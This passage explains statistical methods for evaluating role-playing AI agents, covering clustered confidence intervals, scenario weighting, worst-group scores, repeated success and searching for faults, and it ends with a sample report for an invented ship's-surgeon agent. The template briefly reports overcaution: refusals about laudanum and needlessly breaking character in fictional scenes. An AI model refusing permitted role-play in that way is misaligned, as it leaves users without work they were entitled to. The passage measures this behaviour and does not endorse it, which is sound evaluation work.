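SE = (1/*n*) × √[sum over scenes of (sum of (*s* − *s̄*) within the scene)²]

If one scene's scores are all low, their deviations from the mean add up before the sum is squared, so the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 if the questions are treated as independent. Miller also advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

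Two agents that face the same scenes should be compared scene by scene. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's in each scene removes the variation that comes from some scenes being harder for both agents. The confidence interval for the average difference is then usually narrower than one calculated from the two agents' separate intervals.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) corrected and extended Miller's advice in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They showed that the usual formulas, including the clustered one, give intervals that are too narrow in small tests. If an agent passes all 20 scenes, for example, the usual formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for pass rates, runs from 84 to 100 per cent. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, also did badly in small samples. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model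 that included the groups was accurate at every sample size they tried.

It also helps to state which scenes the interval covers. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all the runs as independent made the interval about half the proper width for the wider population and twice the proper width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for the wider population, the test could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

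A studio whose game contains exactly 60 scripted scenes needs only the fixed-set interval. For such cases, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes running every task once and repeating a random selection. With 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs, 220 tasks were repeated. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average than choosing runs at random from the whole set, by a median of 30.6 per cent. The intervals apply only to those 880 tasks.

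Most developers want to know about scenes they haven't written yet, so they need the wider interval. If the claim also covers new characters, the tester must treat characters as sampled too. A design with 240 character-scenario pairs has only 30 independent characters.

### How much each scenario should count

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much weighting can matter. The benchmark tests agents that operate PHREEQC, a program for simulating water chemistry. It has 200 questions from 21 scenarios, but one scenario has a single question and another has 19. The single-question scenario makes up 0.5 per cent of the score if every question counts equally, but 4.8 per cent if every scenario counts equally.

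GPT-5.2 got that single question wrong. It averaged 54.0 per cent by question and 51.0 per cent by scenario, and a correct answer would have raised its scenario average to 55.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 got the question right and averaged 72.5 per cent by question and 73.6 per cent by scenario, so the gap between the two models was 18.5 points by question and 22.6 points by scenario. A single answer is also an unreliable basis for 4.8 per cent of a score. Zhang and colleagues compared four runs of GPT-5.1 and found that it answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

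Role-playing tests have the same problem when scenes differ in length. Pell's letter to a dead boy's mother is one reply, whereas the fever scene may contain ten. Counting every reply equally would then give the letter a tenth of the fever scene's weight, although it may be the hardest thing Pell has to write. Weighting scenarios equally is the better default when each one stands for a different kind of situation, but the tester should then run the letter several times so that its score doesn't depend on one reply. To estimate performance in typical use, the tester should instead weight each kind of scene by how often users meet it. Either way, the tester needs to choose the weights before seeing the results.

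### What an average hides

Suppose agent A scores 80 in all 20 scenes. Agent B scores 95 in 16 scenes and 20 in the other four, which are all deathbed scenes. Both average 80, but only agent A is fit for a story in which patients die.

Reporting the worst group of scenes reveals the difference if the tester defines the groups in advance. Otherwise, the tester can easily find a group that looks bad by chance. For example, an agent might be equally good in every scene, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. If the tester divides 20 single runs into five groups of four, the lowest group will average about 3.5 points below the agent's true score by chance alone.

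Small groups of scenes also have wide confidence intervals. With ten scenes in a group, one run each and the variances from the pilot, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gap within the group has to be about 10 points to be clear. A developer who cares about deathbed scenes needs more of them, even if the overall average is already precise.

An average can also hide how often the same agent fails in the same scene. In the five runs of *AgentLens* described earlier, the coding agent passed 16 of the 32 test points in some runs but not others. Yet its overall quality score barely changed, with a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of 0.94, because gains on some points offset losses on others.

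If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of staying in character in each independent run, the chance that it does so in eight runs in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. The calculation needs care when the chance differs between scenes. Compare two agents that both succeed in 90 per cent of runs overall:

| Agent | Succeeds in eight repeats of one scene, on average | Succeeds in eight scenes picked at random |
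|---|---|---|
| 90% chance in every scene | 43% | 43% |
| Always succeeds in nine-tenths of scenes, never in the rest | 90% | 43% |

The first column matters for an exam that uses the same scene with every student, and the second for a player who goes through eight different scenes. *AgentLens* reported a mixture of reliable and unreliable test points. The agent passed 72.5 per cent of all runs. If it had had the same chance of passing at every test point, it would have passed all five runs at about 20 per cent of the points, but it passed all five at 47 per cent. Testers should therefore count repeated successes for each scenario rather than calculate them from the overall average.

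The choice of headline figure depends on who bears the cost of a failure:

| Figure | Best when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Users meet a mixture of scenes and a weak one does little harm | Choosing between two agents for an adventure game |
| Worst group | Some users keep meeting the weak scenes, or failing there is serious | Players of the German edition; grieving users of a companion app |
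| Repeated success | One failure spoils the whole experience or makes results incomparable | A simulated patient in a medical exam |

Most reports should include all three figures, with the most relevant first. Dangerous failures, such as missing a real crisis, need a separate count whichever figure comes first.

### Precise scores and undiscovered failures

A score can become precise long before a test has found most of the agent's faults. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) measured both the precision of the score and the discovery of faults, using a panel of 32 simulated users. One language model played all the users, each with a different personality and level of expertise. The users talked to a chatbot about 15 tasks, such as fixing an account problem, then scored it and noted any issues. Jung and Na repeated this with a second chatbot and another model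 playing the same panel, for 960 conversations in total.

Reliability here means how consistently a panel's scores distinguished between the tasks. For the first chatbot, reliability rose from 0.29 with one panel member to 0.77 with eight and 0.93 with all 32. Eight members therefore gave 82 per cent of the full panel's reliability, but they found only 42 per cent of the distinct issues it found. The number of distinct issues grew roughly in proportion to *N*^0.69, where *N* is the size of the panel, so doubling the panel increased the number found by about 60 per cent.

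The exponent is uncertain because it ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, depending on how similar two notes had to be to count as the same issue. Nobody checked whether each issue was a real fault, and the tasks were not role-play. But the general pattern is credible, because a control with 32 identical members and no personas produced almost the same curves.

A small test can easily miss a rare failure. If Pell reveals the typhus case too early in 1 per cent of conversations, a test of 57 independent conversations has a 56 per cent chance of missing the fault. The tester would need 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even if 129 independent conversations showed no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate would be 2.3 per cent. If the 129 consist of three runs in each of 43 scenes, and the fault depends entirely on the scene, they count as only 43 independent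 conversations, and the limit rises to 6.7 per cent.

It therefore makes sense to split the budget between measuring the score and searching for faults. The search should use many different scenes and users, including people who know which questions are likely to expose faults. In Jung and Na's study, the eight expert personas uncovered 114 categories of issue, while the seven novices uncovered 60. For Pell, a naval historian and a nurse would be good choices. Results from the search should stay out of the average score, because conversations designed to cause failures don't represent ordinary use.

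### A one-page report

This template is filled in for an invented test of two versions of the Pell agent. Scores are out of 100, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. A run passes if Pell shows every required behaviour and no forbidden one.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion and the decision it supports | The new version plays Pell better than the current one in the scenes described below. Release it after improving the deathbed scenes. |
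| Population | The characters, scenarios, users, languages and lengths that the claim covers | Pell only, aboard ship in 1853, in English, for up to 20 turns. Scenes involve orders, deathbeds, quarrels, comedy, quiet talk or requests for drugs. |
| Not covered | Likely uses that the test left out | Other characters, the German edition and longer conversations |
| Sample | How the testers chose the scenarios, how many there were and how often each ran | 48 scenarios that the test team wrote to a fixed brief, eight of each kind, with three runs each: 144 conversations per version |
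| Reason for size | The target from the pilot | An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference |
| Set-up | Exact versions, dates and settings of the agents, simulated users and judges | Complete list and prompts attached; all runs 9–13 November 2026 |
| Judge check | Agreement with people for each kind of scene | Average within 3 points of people's scores in all six kinds |
| Mean | Each score, the difference and the weights | New 81 (77 to 85), current 75 (71 to 79). Difference 6 (2 to 10), scene by scene. All scenarios count equally. |
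| Worst group | The lowest of the groups defined in advance | Deathbeds: new 66 (56 to 76), current 70 (60 to 80). The difference is unclear. |
| Repeated success | Scenarios in which every run passed | New: all three runs passed in 31 of 48 scenarios, or 65% (50 to 77) |
| Unfamiliar scenes | Both scores and the drop | New: 83 in kinds of scene used for tuning, 79 in other kinds, a drop of 4 |
| Refusals | Number and reasons | New: none. Current: 2 of 144, both about laudanum. |
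| Safety | Both error rates, from a separate set of scenes | New: missed 0 of 20 real crises and broke character needlessly in 2 of 20 fictional ones. The true rate of missed crises could still be as high as 14%. |
| Search for faults | Effort and findings, separate from the scores | 100 conversations with hostile or expert users found nine distinct faults in the new version; list attached. |
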